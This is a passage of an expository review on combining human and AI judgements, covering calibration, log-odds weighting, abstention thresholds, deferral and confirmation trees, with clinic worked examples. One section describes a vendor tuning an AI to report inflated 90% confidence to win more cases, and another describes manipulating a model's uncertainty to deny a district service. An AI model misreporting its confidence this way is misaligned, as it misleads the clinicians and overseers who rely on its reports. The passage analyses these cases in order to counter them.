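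The difference of 15 points probably overstates the effect of alignment. Showing people cards biased towards the AI's figure also makes their mistakes resemble the AI's, so the AI has fewer chances to correct them. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found less disagreement between first guesses and the AI in that group. They also report that the theoretical limits on performance hardly differed between groups, so they can't explain a gap this large. The multicalibrated group gives a cleaner comparison because its cards had the same bias and only the AI's figures changed. Its gain was small, though multicalibration removed less than half of the maximum alignment error.

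### Learning when to follow the AI

Alignment may also make good decisions easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study someone who sees her own confidence and the AI's in each case, makes a yes-or-no decision, and then finds out the right answer. They measure her regret, which is how much worse she does in total than someone who knew the best policy from the start.

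Without alignment, she may have to learn what to do for every combination of the two levels. If she has 4 levels of confidence and the AI has 100, there are 400 combinations. The paper proves that on some problems every learning method has a regret of at least the order of

√(human levels × AI levels × number of cases).

Under perfect alignment, the best policy is much simpler. Each level of her own confidence has a threshold, and she should act when the AI's confidence exceeds it. She then has only 4 thresholds to learn, and the formula no longer includes the number of AI levels, though it gains a logarithmic factor. When she has few levels of confidence relative to the number of cases, the formula no longer includes the number of human levels either.

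A log-odds rule is a special case of this policy. Under that rule, with an even prior, independent evidence and equally harmful errors, a clinician who puts the chance of disease at 25% should treat if the AI's figure is above 75%, and one who puts it at 40% should treat if the AI's is above 60%. Thresholds learned from experience require only alignment, not independence or calibration, so people can use them to adjust how much they rely on an AI without calculating a weight.

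Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested their method on data from two experiments, including the card game. A learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that didn't, as long as a weaker form of alignment held. The results require feedback on every case, whatever the decision. A doctor who starts antibiotics while waiting for a laboratory culture gets that feedback, but the skin clinic doesn't, because it never gets a laboratory result for the moles it leaves in place.

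### What one label leaves out

Multicalibration uses the person's confidence, but many systems record only her answer. Nalisnick and colleagues examine how this affects a combined decision. They define calibration relative to a grouping of cases and assume that the person and the AI are each calibrated for their own grouping. The person reports only a single label, drawn at random according to the probability she assigns to each answer.

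Suppose an AI gives 200 patients a 75% chance of cancer. The dermatologist can distinguish the 100 whose moles have been growing, who have a 90% chance, from the other 100, who have a 60% chance. She therefore records "cancer" for 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. For each of these 150 patients, the combining formula receives the same inputs, an AI output of 75% and a label of "cancer". On average, 117 of them have cancer (90% of 90 plus 60% of 60), so the best possible formula returns 78% for all of them. That is calibrated overall but too low for the growing moles and too high for the others. For the 50 patients she labels "no cancer", the formula returns 66%. Its two outputs differ by only 12 percentage points, although she could distinguish groups whose chances differ by 30.

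Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss occurs whenever her labels aren't fully predictable from her groups, the AI can't separate those groups, and the groups differ in how common the disease is. The proof also requires a technical condition that keeps errors from averaging out. The AI's calibration is preserved because the formula uses its full probabilities. Several independent labels from the same person would gradually recover her probability, but asking her for it directly is simpler. The confidence ratings in Yáñez and colleagues' experiment were useful even though they were not calibrated probabilities.

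Improving the AI's calibration can make a combination worse. Kerrigan and colleagues' method assumes that the human's label and the AI's output are independent given the true label, which becomes less plausible as the AI uses more of the information the human has. In the extreme case, the AI gives the ideal probability based on the information they share. The human's label then adds nothing, but the formula still counts it as independent evidence, so the combined probability is overconfident.

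Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on the ImageNet-16H pictures, where people and the classifier see the same image. They varied the classifier's temperature and found that the best-calibrated version never produced the best combination. This is compatible with Kerrigan and colleagues' finding that combinations did best when the classifier was *close* to calibrated. A second test used photographs of skin lesions, with other models standing in for the humans. When the simulated human knew only the patient's age, sex and the location of the lesion, the best-calibrated classifier also gave the best combination. When the simulated human was a copy of the classifier, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination. If the human's and the AI's evidence overlaps, a temperature that makes the AI less calibrated can improve the combination, because it then acts as a trust level.

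Delegation avoids this loss because whoever decides a case uses their own judgement in full. The result then depends on the router, the component that chooses who decides. Suppose the AI has a 75% chance of being right on each of 200 cases and the router estimates the dermatologist's chance at 80%. It sends her all of them, and she gets 160 right. But if she is right about 95% of the 100 patients she has known for years and only 65% of the rest, sending the rest to the AI would give 170 correct decisions. The router's 80% is calibrated for the 200 patients together, but it doesn't distinguish the patients she has known for years from the others.

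A router can make this distinction if the clinic's records include how long she has known each patient, but not if her advantage depends on something a patient tells her in the examination room. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the router must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where the human is better. The more detailed her expertise, the more of it the router has to reproduce, until there is little reason to consult her. They therefore consider combination more natural than delegation when the human has a lot of information that the AI lacks.

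### Whether calibration changes what people do

When an AI assists a person, an accurate probability is useful only if the person responds to it appropriately. Nizri and colleagues tested this with 150 online workers who saw rain forecasts and 175 who judged loan applications. Each person saw 20 cases. In the rain task, calibration reduced the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8. But calibration hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the model. They followed it marginally more closely for rain and slightly less closely for loans.

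The researchers also tried a correction from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to this theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the curve Nizri and colleagues used, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. On the log-odds scale, this resembles a trust level of 0.6 to 0.7. The correction displays more extreme figures so that people perceive the calibrated ones.

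In both tasks, people's decisions followed the corrected probabilities more closely than those that were only calibrated. Stated trust did not differ between these versions, which is further evidence that questionnaires can miss changes in reliance. However, people can follow a model more closely without making better decisions. The corrected probabilities are also more extreme and therefore more spread out, which can raise their correlation with decisions even if people respond to each percentage point as they did before.

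Dreyfuss and Hoong instead removed detail from the AI's message. About 150 loan specialists approved or denied real past loan applications and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. Depending on the condition, they saw no AI output, the AI's probability of repayment, or only whether that probability was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. With the 50% threshold, decisions were 4 percentage points more accurate and about 7% faster than with the full probability, and 6 points more accurate than without the AI.

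Less information can help people who combine evidence badly. In this experiment, the specialists' own impressions added nothing to the AI's score, so they should have followed the AI. Suppose the AI gives a 60% chance of repayment and a specialist's impression is 25%. If she treats the two as independent, she arrives at 33% and wrongly denies the loan. If she instead sees only "above 50%", and scores above 50% average 80%, she arrives at 57% and approves it. Showing only "above 50%" can also cause new mistakes. A specialist whose impression is 15% would approve a loan after seeing a score of 95%, but after seeing "above 50%" she arrives at only 41% and wrongly denies it.

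Even the best message closed only 40% of the gap to ideal decisions, a gain of 4 points. The result may not carry over to specialists who know something the AI doesn't. As Dreyfuss and Hoong mention, Agarwal and others found in 2025 that coarse scores did not help online workers check facts. Coarsening is also a poor choice for a clinic that combines judgements with a formula, because it discards the case-by-case confidence that lets the weaker judge change a decision. Men gained nearly four times as much from AI assistance as women did, mainly because men were more willing to rely on it. The researchers predict from their model that choosing a message for each specialist would add another 2.5 points, but they haven't tested this.

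Another experiment, in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), tested whether an AI's probabilities can teach people to state better ones. In it, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with correct answers, then with an AI that was 94% accurate, and then took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second saw the same probabilities after a correction equivalent to temperature scaling, which moved more than 80% of them to at most 10% or at least 90%. A third saw only the AI's answers.

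Only the group with the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. Its members were overconfident at the start, when they should have said about 65% instead of 90%. By the end, they should have said about 77% instead of 90% (both figures ignore a small general bias in the answers). Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, with no clear difference between them. People had apparently learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to be less certain about.

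A trust-weighted rule would gain little from this kind of learning, since fitting a coefficient to the person's log-odds already removes general overconfidence. The learning matters more when people make the decision themselves, and the best way to show them the AI's confidence may then depend on the purpose. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that exaggerating an AI's confidence could improve decisions made with the AI present, whereas the opposite adjustment helped these learners. The cell experiment tested novices on one task in a single session, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

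### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

An AI can be calibrated and still give no help in deciding which of its answers to accept, like the program that returned 1/3 for every patient. Such an AI lacks what Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call metacognitive sensitivity. They measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. This is 0.5 if the AI's confidence never varies and 1 if its right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

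Temperature scaling can't improve sensitivity on yes-or-no questions, because it makes every answer more or less confident but keeps their ranking by confidence the same. The same is true of a single trust level. Sensitivity, which made case-specific weights valuable in the earlier example of clear and blurred images, has to come from the AI itself.

Li and Steyvers derive a formula for the accuracy of an ideal decision maker who uses the AI's confidence to choose between her own answer and the AI's. They also ran an experiment in which 110 people judged which of four colours was most common among moving dots. Participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answers. The last column below gives the formula's result for someone with a 55% chance of being right on every question.

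| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

With AI accuracy fixed at 66%, people did better as sensitivity rose. The AI in the last row was right only 55% of the time, but it helped people more than the first three did, because its confidence revealed nearly all its mistakes. (People can exceed the last column because their own chance of being right varied and they had some sense of when it was high.)

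A sensitivity of 0.99 is extreme, and a clinic will seldom have to give up accuracy to get more sensitivity. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and sensitivity across 102 versions of language models on one reading test. Their participants also saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, which made it unusually easy to learn what the AI's confidence meant.

### When the AI benefits from being followed

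Calibration treats the AI's confidence as a measurement, but a vendor can also use it to gain influence over decisions. Suppose a clinic lets the AI decide whenever its reported confidence exceeds the clinician's accuracy of 75%, and pays the vendor for each case the AI decides. The AI is right in 90% of one half of the cases and 60% of the other. If it reports those figures as its confidence, it decides half the cases, and the clinic is right 82.5% of the time. If the vendor tunes it to report 90% every time, it decides every case, and the clinic's accuracy falls to 75%.

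The clinic would eventually notice that answers the AI gives with 90% confidence are right only 75% of the time. It could recalibrate the output to 75% or lower its trust in the AI, but neither change would show which answers should have been given 90% and which 60%. The AI's confidence has lost its sensitivity, so the clinic can do no better than the clinician alone.

Changing the payment works better. The clinic can charge the vendor a penalty equal to the squared difference between the AI's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then costs the vendor 0.24 on average if the AI reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%. The penalty has to outweigh what the vendor earns from the extra cases, so a clinic that pays generously for each decision may still receive inflated confidence.

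## Letting the AI abstain or hand cases over

A clinic can use the AI's confidence to decide whether to use its output at all, instead of weighting the output. In selective prediction, the AI answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and is meant to lower the error rate among the answered cases.

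Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 patients and its confidence is calibrated. It is 95% sure of its answer for 500 of them, 80% sure for 300 and 60% sure for 200. In the last column of the table, each error counts four times as much as sending a patient to a specialist for review.

| The AI answers when it is | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answered cases | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
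| 60% sure or more | 100% | 165 | 16.5% | 660 |
| 80% sure or more | 80% | 85 | 10.6% | 540 |
| 95% sure | 50% | 25 | 5.0% | 600 |

C. K. Chow worked out the best trade-off in 1970. The AI should answer when the expected cost of its being wrong is less than the cost of a review, so the best threshold is

1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error).

If preventing one error is worth four reviews, the threshold is 75%, and the AI should answer for the 800 patients it is most confident about. If preventing an error is worth ten reviews, the threshold rises to 90%, and the AI should answer for only the top 500.

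The formula requires calibrated confidence. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, therefore recommends that a clinic first calibrate the AI and then derive the threshold from the costs. If the clinic instead tunes the AI's temperature to minimize the total cost, it distorts the probabilities used in the formula.

### When a higher threshold helps

Raising the confidence threshold can make the answered cases less accurate. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time when its confidence is between 70% and 80%, but only 75% of the time when its confidence is higher. Raising the threshold from 70% to 80% then discards the more accurate answers. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) calls such a band an inversion zone and proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if there are no inversion zones. The proof is that raising the threshold past a band removes its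 cases from the average, which falls exactly when those cases were more accurate than the ones that remain.

Calibrated confidence has no inversion zones, but an uncalibrated score can also avoid them, because only the order of the cases matters. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, Rabanser (2025) divides the gap between a real system and a perfect ranking into five sources of error and confirms the previous section's point that calibration alone can't repair a bad ranking. Doku calls the theorem's conditions straightforward and considers them mainly useful as a test institutions can run on past cases before setting a threshold.

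One of Doku's examples uses the records of 10,000 hospital patients. A model assigned each patient to one of 12 care pathways. There were no inversion zones across the five confidence bands, so accuracy rose steadily with the threshold, but coverage fell quickly.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
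| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

A hospital that demanded 98.6% accuracy would automate about 90 of the 10,000 cases.

Doku also shows how a threshold can fail when conditions change. A model predicted how people would rate films, and its confidence depended on how many past ratings it had for the person and the film. When it had to predict ratings from a later period, abstaining on the least certain 10% reduced its typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035. A large number of old ratings doesn't help if tastes have changed since. Disagreement between five versions of the model was a better measure of uncertainty, and abstaining on 25% by that measure reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A clinic could have the same problem after replacing its cameras if the AI's confidence depended on how many similar photographs from the old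 cameras it had seen.

### What a threshold can guarantee

Even if the AI ranks cases perfectly, its accuracy is limited by the information it can observe. Given this information, each patient has a most likely answer, and no system that sees only the same information can expect to be right more often than that answer would be. Brom proves that accuracy among answered cases therefore can't exceed the average probability of the most likely answer over those cases. For a given coverage, the best rule is to give the most likely answer and to accept the cases where its probability is highest, which is Chow's rule again.

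If the probabilities in the example with 1,000 patients are the best that anyone could derive from the photographs, no rule for accepting cases can reach 97% accuracy at any coverage. The clinic would have to give the AI more information, such as the patient's history, or ask a coarser question, such as whether the mole needs a biopsy instead of which disease it is.

A more practical problem is that a threshold chosen from past data can miss its accuracy target. A clinic that wants 95% accuracy might pick the lowest threshold at which the AI was right 95% of the time on past cases. Since that threshold only just passed, the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 95% as above it. Brom tested this with two families of models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. Thresholds chosen this way missed the target accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. A stricter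 method called Learn then Test, which starts at the highest threshold and moves down only while a statistical test supports the conclusion that the target is met, achieved the target in all 190.

Such guarantees require more data than a small clinic may have. Starting from the uniform Beta prior used earlier for track records, the clinic needs at least 58 answered cases without an error to be 95% sure that accuracy exceeds 95%, and at least 298 to be equally sure that it exceeds 99%. The guarantee also applies only to cases like those in the records. When Brom chose a threshold for one commercial model using English requests, the 95% accuracy guarantee held in only 8 of 51 other language settings.

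Abstention can also be misused. Rabanser shows that an institution can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny people a service while the model's accuracy remains high. For example, a lender could make its model unsure about applicants from one district and send them all to a slow manual review. A calibration check on that district would reveal this, because the model would be right far more often than its confidence implied.

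### Comparing the AI with the person who takes over

Chow's rule charges the same price for every abstention, whoever takes over the case and however well they do. Deferral compares the two parties instead. If the only aim is accuracy, the clinic should hand a case to the human when

P(human is right | case) > P(AI is right | case).

The results can be very different from those of a confidence threshold. Suppose the clinic knows how often its dermatologist is right in each group of the 1,000 patients.

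| AI's confidence | Patients | AI right | Dermatologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 475 | 460 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 270 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 835 | 840 |

If the AI abstains when it is only 60% sure, the dermatologist receives the 200 cases that are hard for everybody. Together they are right 475 + 240 + 110 = 825 times, which is worse than either alone. Under the deferral rule, she receives the middle group instead, and they are right 475 + 270 + 120 = 865 times. Abstaining on low confidence works only if the human's accuracy falls less than the AI's on the cases where the AI is unsure.

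The clinic may also want to count the dermatologist's time. It should then hand a case over only if

cost of an error × (human's chance of being right − AI's chance) > cost of a review.

In the middle group, the reviewer's chance of being right is 10 percentage points higher than the AI's, so it takes ten reviews on average to avoid one error. Handing these patients over is worthwhile only if avoiding one error is worth more than the effort of ten reviews. If the reviewer is always right, the formula reduces to Chow's threshold.

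### Learning to defer

The AI can estimate its own chance of being right, but the clinic has to estimate the human's chance from past cases that include her decision and the true answer. One approach is to train the AI first and then fit a second model that predicts when she will be right, but the AI may then use much of its capacity on cases she already handles well. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues framed deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of the human and the AI. The AI could then learn to account for the human's strengths during training.

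Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) turned this into a standard classification problem by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. During training, the model pays a penalty for each case of

−log(probability of the right answer) − log(probability of "defer"),

where the second term counts only if the human was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the "defer" option gets the highest score exactly when the human is more likely to be right than the AI's best answer. For example, suppose the chance of cancer is 70% and the dermatologist has an 80% chance of being right. The penalty is smallest when the model gives scores of 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 to "cancer", 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 to "no cancer" and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 to "defer", so the case goes to her.

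The method finds the right rule given enough data, but real routers have limited records and need the fine calibration discussed in the previous section. They also usually treat the human's accuracy as fixed, although a dermatologist who receives only the AI's difficult cases may become more careful or more tired, or may infer from the referral that the AI was unsure.

### From medical images to checking facts

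Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues applied deferral to medical images in CoDoC, a system they published in 2023. It used past cases to identify the AI scores for which clinicians' decisions were more reliable than the AI's. On data from breast cancer screening in the UK, the researchers compared CoDoC with the usual practice of having two readers and an arbitrator. CoDoC reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the researchers used existing records, the test couldn't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases that the system handed over.

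A later study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), examined people who received such cases. It concerns amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems. The task was to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its rating was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict. Sentences with a confidence of 62% or lower went to human raters recruited online, who decided by majority vote.

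| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Human majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Routing by AI confidence | 89.3% | 71.3% |

Routing was more accurate than either people or the AI alone because people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was unsure, although they did worse overall. Routing gave about 30 more correct answers than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because accuracy on these same sentences was near its highest there, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. But a range of thresholds below 74% also improved on the AI, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

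The researchers then gave the human raters different kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. Individual raters without assistance were right 69.3% of the time. Search results and quotations selected by the AI raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of assistance reliably helped. Showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence helped people when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. This fits the evidence that people struggle to tell good AI advice from bad, and suggests that assistance on deferred cases should supply evidence without a verdict.

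With enough evidence-assisted raters for a majority vote, the whole system reached 91.3%. Some of the gain over the comparison figure of 89.3% may have come from practice, because that figure came from an earlier round and raters were improving. In a later round, individual accuracy without assistance on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and routing with unassisted raters reached 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped, and verdicts shown with reasoning and confidence made people less accurate. A clinic that never updates its threshold could have the same problem, because the right cases to hand over change as its staff learn.

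### Automate, assist or leave people alone

A clinic that hands a case over still has to decide whether to show the person the AI's output. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to make both choices from one curve. Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and V(*x*) the chance that a person who sees this figure classifies the statement correctly. Following the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide when

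V(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

For example, if people who see an AI probability of 95% are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide. People should decide if they are right 75% of the time when they see 60%. As in the earlier model of overlapping evidence, automation improves accuracy only because people use the evidence imperfectly.

The curve also indicates how precisely to show people the AI's probability. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), people do best on average when they see the exact probability. Otherwise, grouping some probabilities together can be better, perhaps because people stop looking for evidence themselves when the AI is very confident.

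Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in an online experiment on fact-checking. Participants each assessed 30 statements with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o and could search the web. The estimated curve was approximately convex, and people did worse than the AI alone when the AI was confident. In a second stage, participants each assessed 40 statements, eight under each of five policies whose results the researchers had predicted from the first stage. The researchers planned to have 2,000 participants in the second stage, according to their preregistration (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*).

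| Does the AI decide when confident? | What people see in the other cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | AI's probability | Best policy |
| Yes | No AI output | Not distinguishable from the best |
| No | AI's probability | Best policy without automation |
| No | One of three probabilities (low, middle or high) | Not distinguishable from the exact probability |
| No | No AI output | Significantly worse than the exact probability |

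All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its uncertain probabilities for the rest added almost nothing.

The experiment also provides evidence against trust-weighted rules, at least for this task. The best policy in the table used no formula to combine the AI's probabilities with people's stated probabilities, yet it came close to the accuracy the researchers calculated for an ideal combination. The researchers also point out that people might exaggerate their answers if they know a formula will use them. But the participants were laypeople checking statements that anyone could look up. A formula can improve accuracy more when the person has evidence that the AI lacks, as the radiologists did in the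 2024 experiment described earlier.

People again gave the AI too little influence, though for a different reason than the radiologists. They gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but gave their own evidence too much. Both mistakes lower the AI's weight relative to people's own evidence, so they can lead to the same wrong answers. They need different remedies, because telling people more about the AI's track record won't correct their overconfidence in themselves.

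As Amin and colleagues note, the method avoids modelling human behaviour by assuming that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI conveys. The assumption fails if the human and the AI share a lot of evidence. In the extreme case, the person has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If the AI's probability is 50%, her chance of being right is also 50%. But if the AI reports "50%" for a mixture of cases that the evidence shows to be true and cases that it shows to be false, she is always right. In the experiment, the correlation between human and AI assessments was only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones, so the method's accurate predictions may not carry over to a clinic where the person and the AI read the same scan.

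In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues use the same curve to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than with GPT-4o. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI judge every statement. They calculated this from the earlier participants' behaviour and did not run a new experiment.

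### Narrowing the options

When there are more than two possible answers, the AI can rule some out and leave the person to choose among the rest, which are called a prediction set. A common way to construct this set is conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a cutoff. Suppose the AI gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 12% in 95 out of 100 past cases. For a new patient, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 12%. If the AI gives 50% to melanoma, 30% to a harmless mole, 15% to another skin cancer and 5% to a wart, the dermatologist chooses among the first three. If new patients resemble past ones, the set will contain the true diagnosis 95% of the time, apart from a small correction for the number of past cases. This guarantee is an average over patients, so the sets can miss the true diagnosis more often for some groups.

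A smaller set excludes more wrong answers but also excludes the right one more often. For example, the dermatologist might diagnose 70 of 100 patients correctly on her own. The sets exclude 18 of her 30 wrong answers, and she gets 12 of those 18 cases right on her second choice. But they also exclude the true diagnosis for five patients, three of whom she would have diagnosed correctly. Her total is 70 + 12 − 3 = 79. If the clinic let her choose an answer outside the set, she could get those three right, but she would have to recognise when the AI is wrong, which people find difficult.

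On a yes-or-no question, a prediction set is just a confidence threshold, so it adds nothing to the methods already discussed. If the set contains one answer, the AI has in effect decided, and if it contains both, the dermatologist decides alone.

### Asking a second person only after a disagreement

The hybrid confirmation tree uses disagreement to decide which cases need more human attention. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person, who also judges independently, breaks the tie. Somebody has therefore approved every final decision. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy for independent judges. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the tree is right with probability

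*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*ah*,

and it needs on average

2 − [*ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)]

people per case. With clinicians who are right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time, the tree is right 88% of the time and needs 1.33 clinicians. A majority vote of three clinicians, with the third voting only when the first two disagree, is right 84% of the time and needs 2.38.

The tree always gives the same answer as a majority vote of the two clinicians and the AI. In this example, a majority vote is also the best possible weighted vote, because each clinician has a weight of 1.10 and the AI 1.73, so any two outweigh the third. Using the tree doesn't require estimating these weights. If the AI were right more than 90% of the time, it would outweigh both clinicians together, and following it alone would be more accurate.

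Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and predictions of criminal rearrest. It was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. But it was always less accurate than the AI alone, even where the AI was only slightly better than people. The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but in these data people's judgements were correlated with one another and with the AI's. When the researchers added these correlations to their model, it predicted this result.

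The tree does better against the usual practice of showing a person the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person gave the right answer only 47% of the time. The tree was more accurate overall because the AI was right in most of these disagreements.

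The extra accuracy required a second person to judge between 22% and 49% of the cases, depending on the dataset. Comparing the tree with one advised person therefore favours the tree, and a fairer test would let the advised group consult a second person equally often. The gain also depended on how accurate the second person was. The least accurate third of first judges did 17 points better than with AI advice when the tiebreaker was highly accurate, but 1 point worse when the tiebreaker was also from the least accurate third. On a dataset of fake hotel reviews, where people alone were right only 51% of the time, the tree was less accurate than some versions of AI advice that included explanations.

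In both papers, the tree's results come from recombining judgements that people had already made without AI, so nobody knew that their judgement would be used to break a tie. A clinician who receives a case only after a disagreement knows that it is contested, and could become more careful or assume that the AI is right.

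## The three approaches on the same cases

This hypothetical example applies weighting, recalibration and deferral to the same 400 patients. Half of them have a disease, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. The AI is right 95% of the time for 200 patients and 70% of the time for the other 200, and its stated confidence matches these figures. The clinician is right 85% of the time when she is sure and 65% when she isn't. She is sure about half the patients in each group of 200, and she reports which ones. Her judgements and the AI's are conditionally independent.

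The clinician alone is right (85 + 65)/2 = 75% of the time, and the AI alone is right (95 + 70)/2 = 82.5% of the time. When the clinic defers based on the AI's confidence, it accepts the AI's 95% answers and gives the other 200 patients to the clinician, who is right on 75% of them. Overall accuracy is then (95 + 75)/2 = 85%.

A weighted rule adds the log-odds of the two judgements. The AI's weight is 2.94 when it is 95% confident and 0.85 when it is 70% confident. The clinician's weight is 1.73 when she is sure and 0.62 when she is unsure.

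| AI's confidence | Clinician | Patients | Larger weight | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | sure | 100 | AI | 95 |
| 95% | unsure | 100 | AI | 95 |
| 70% | sure | 100 | clinician | 85 |
| 70% | unsure | 100 | AI | 70 |

The weighted decision gets 345 answers right, or 86.25%. Deferral gets 340 because it follows the clinician even when she is unsure. No rule that uses only the two answers and confidence levels could get more than 345 right, so the weighted decision is what Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the best joint guess.

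For more than half of the patients, neither method needs the clinician, because nothing she reports can outweigh an AI answer with 95% confidence. *Bayesian Online Learning for Consensus Prediction* (2023) applies the same idea to a hospital that consults its radiologists only as much as the model's predictions require.

Weighting loses its advantage over deferral if the clinician gives only a label without a confidence level. The clinic then has to treat all her answers as 75% accurate, with a weight of 1.10. This exceeds the AI's 0.85, so she decides all 200 uncertain cases and accuracy falls back to 85%. Li and Steyvers show that, in general, if a person's confidence never varies, the best policy is to defer to the person whenever the AI's confidence is below a single threshold, which here is 75%.

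### When the AI is overconfident

Suppose the AI is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, but its answers at 70% confidence are as accurate as before. The AI alone is now right 75% of the time. The table shows the number of right answers in each group of 100 patients.

| Rule | AI 95%, clinician sure | AI 95%, clinician unsure | AI 70%, clinician sure | AI 70%, clinician unsure | Accuracy |
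|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting without a discount | 80 | 80 | 85 | 70 | 78.75% |
| Weighting with a trust factor of 0.47 | 85 | 80 | 85 | 65 | 78.75% |
| Weighting after recalibrating each level | 85 | 80 | 85 | 70 | 80% |
| Deferral with the old threshold | 80 | 80 | 85 | 65 | 77.5% |

The trust factor of 0.47 reduces the AI's log-odds to 0.47 × 2.94 = 1.38, which turns its 95% into the correct 80%. A sure clinician can now overrule these answers, as she should. But the factor also reduces the log-odds of the 70% answers from 0.85 to 0.40, so an unsure clinician wrongly overrules them too. No other single factor does better, because it would have to be below 0.59 for a sure clinician to overrule the 95% answers and above 0.73 for the 70% answers to outweigh an unsure one. Any factor between 0.59 and 0.73 meets neither condition and lowers accuracy to 77.5%.

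Recalibrating each confidence level separately avoids this by changing 95% to 80% and leaving 70% alone. This amounts to using a trust level of 0.47 for outputs of 95% and 1 for outputs of 70%.

Deferral has the lowest accuracy in the table, but better calibration would not improve it. The corrected figures of 80% and 70% are still on opposite sides of the 75% switch-point, so the same patients would go to the clinician. Ranking the AI's answers correctly is enough for abstention, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also proves, but not for comparing the AI with a person. If the AI's 95% answers were right only 72% of the time, they would still rank above its 70% answers, but the clinician would do better on both. The old threshold would then give 73.5% accuracy, lower than the clinician's alone.

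The full gain from recalibration also requires more human work. Because the clinician can overrule even the AI's most confident answers when she is sure, the clinic has to consult her about all 400 patients. The additional 200 consultations produce five more right answers. A busy clinic might reasonably consult her only about the AI's 70% answers and accept 78.75% accuracy.

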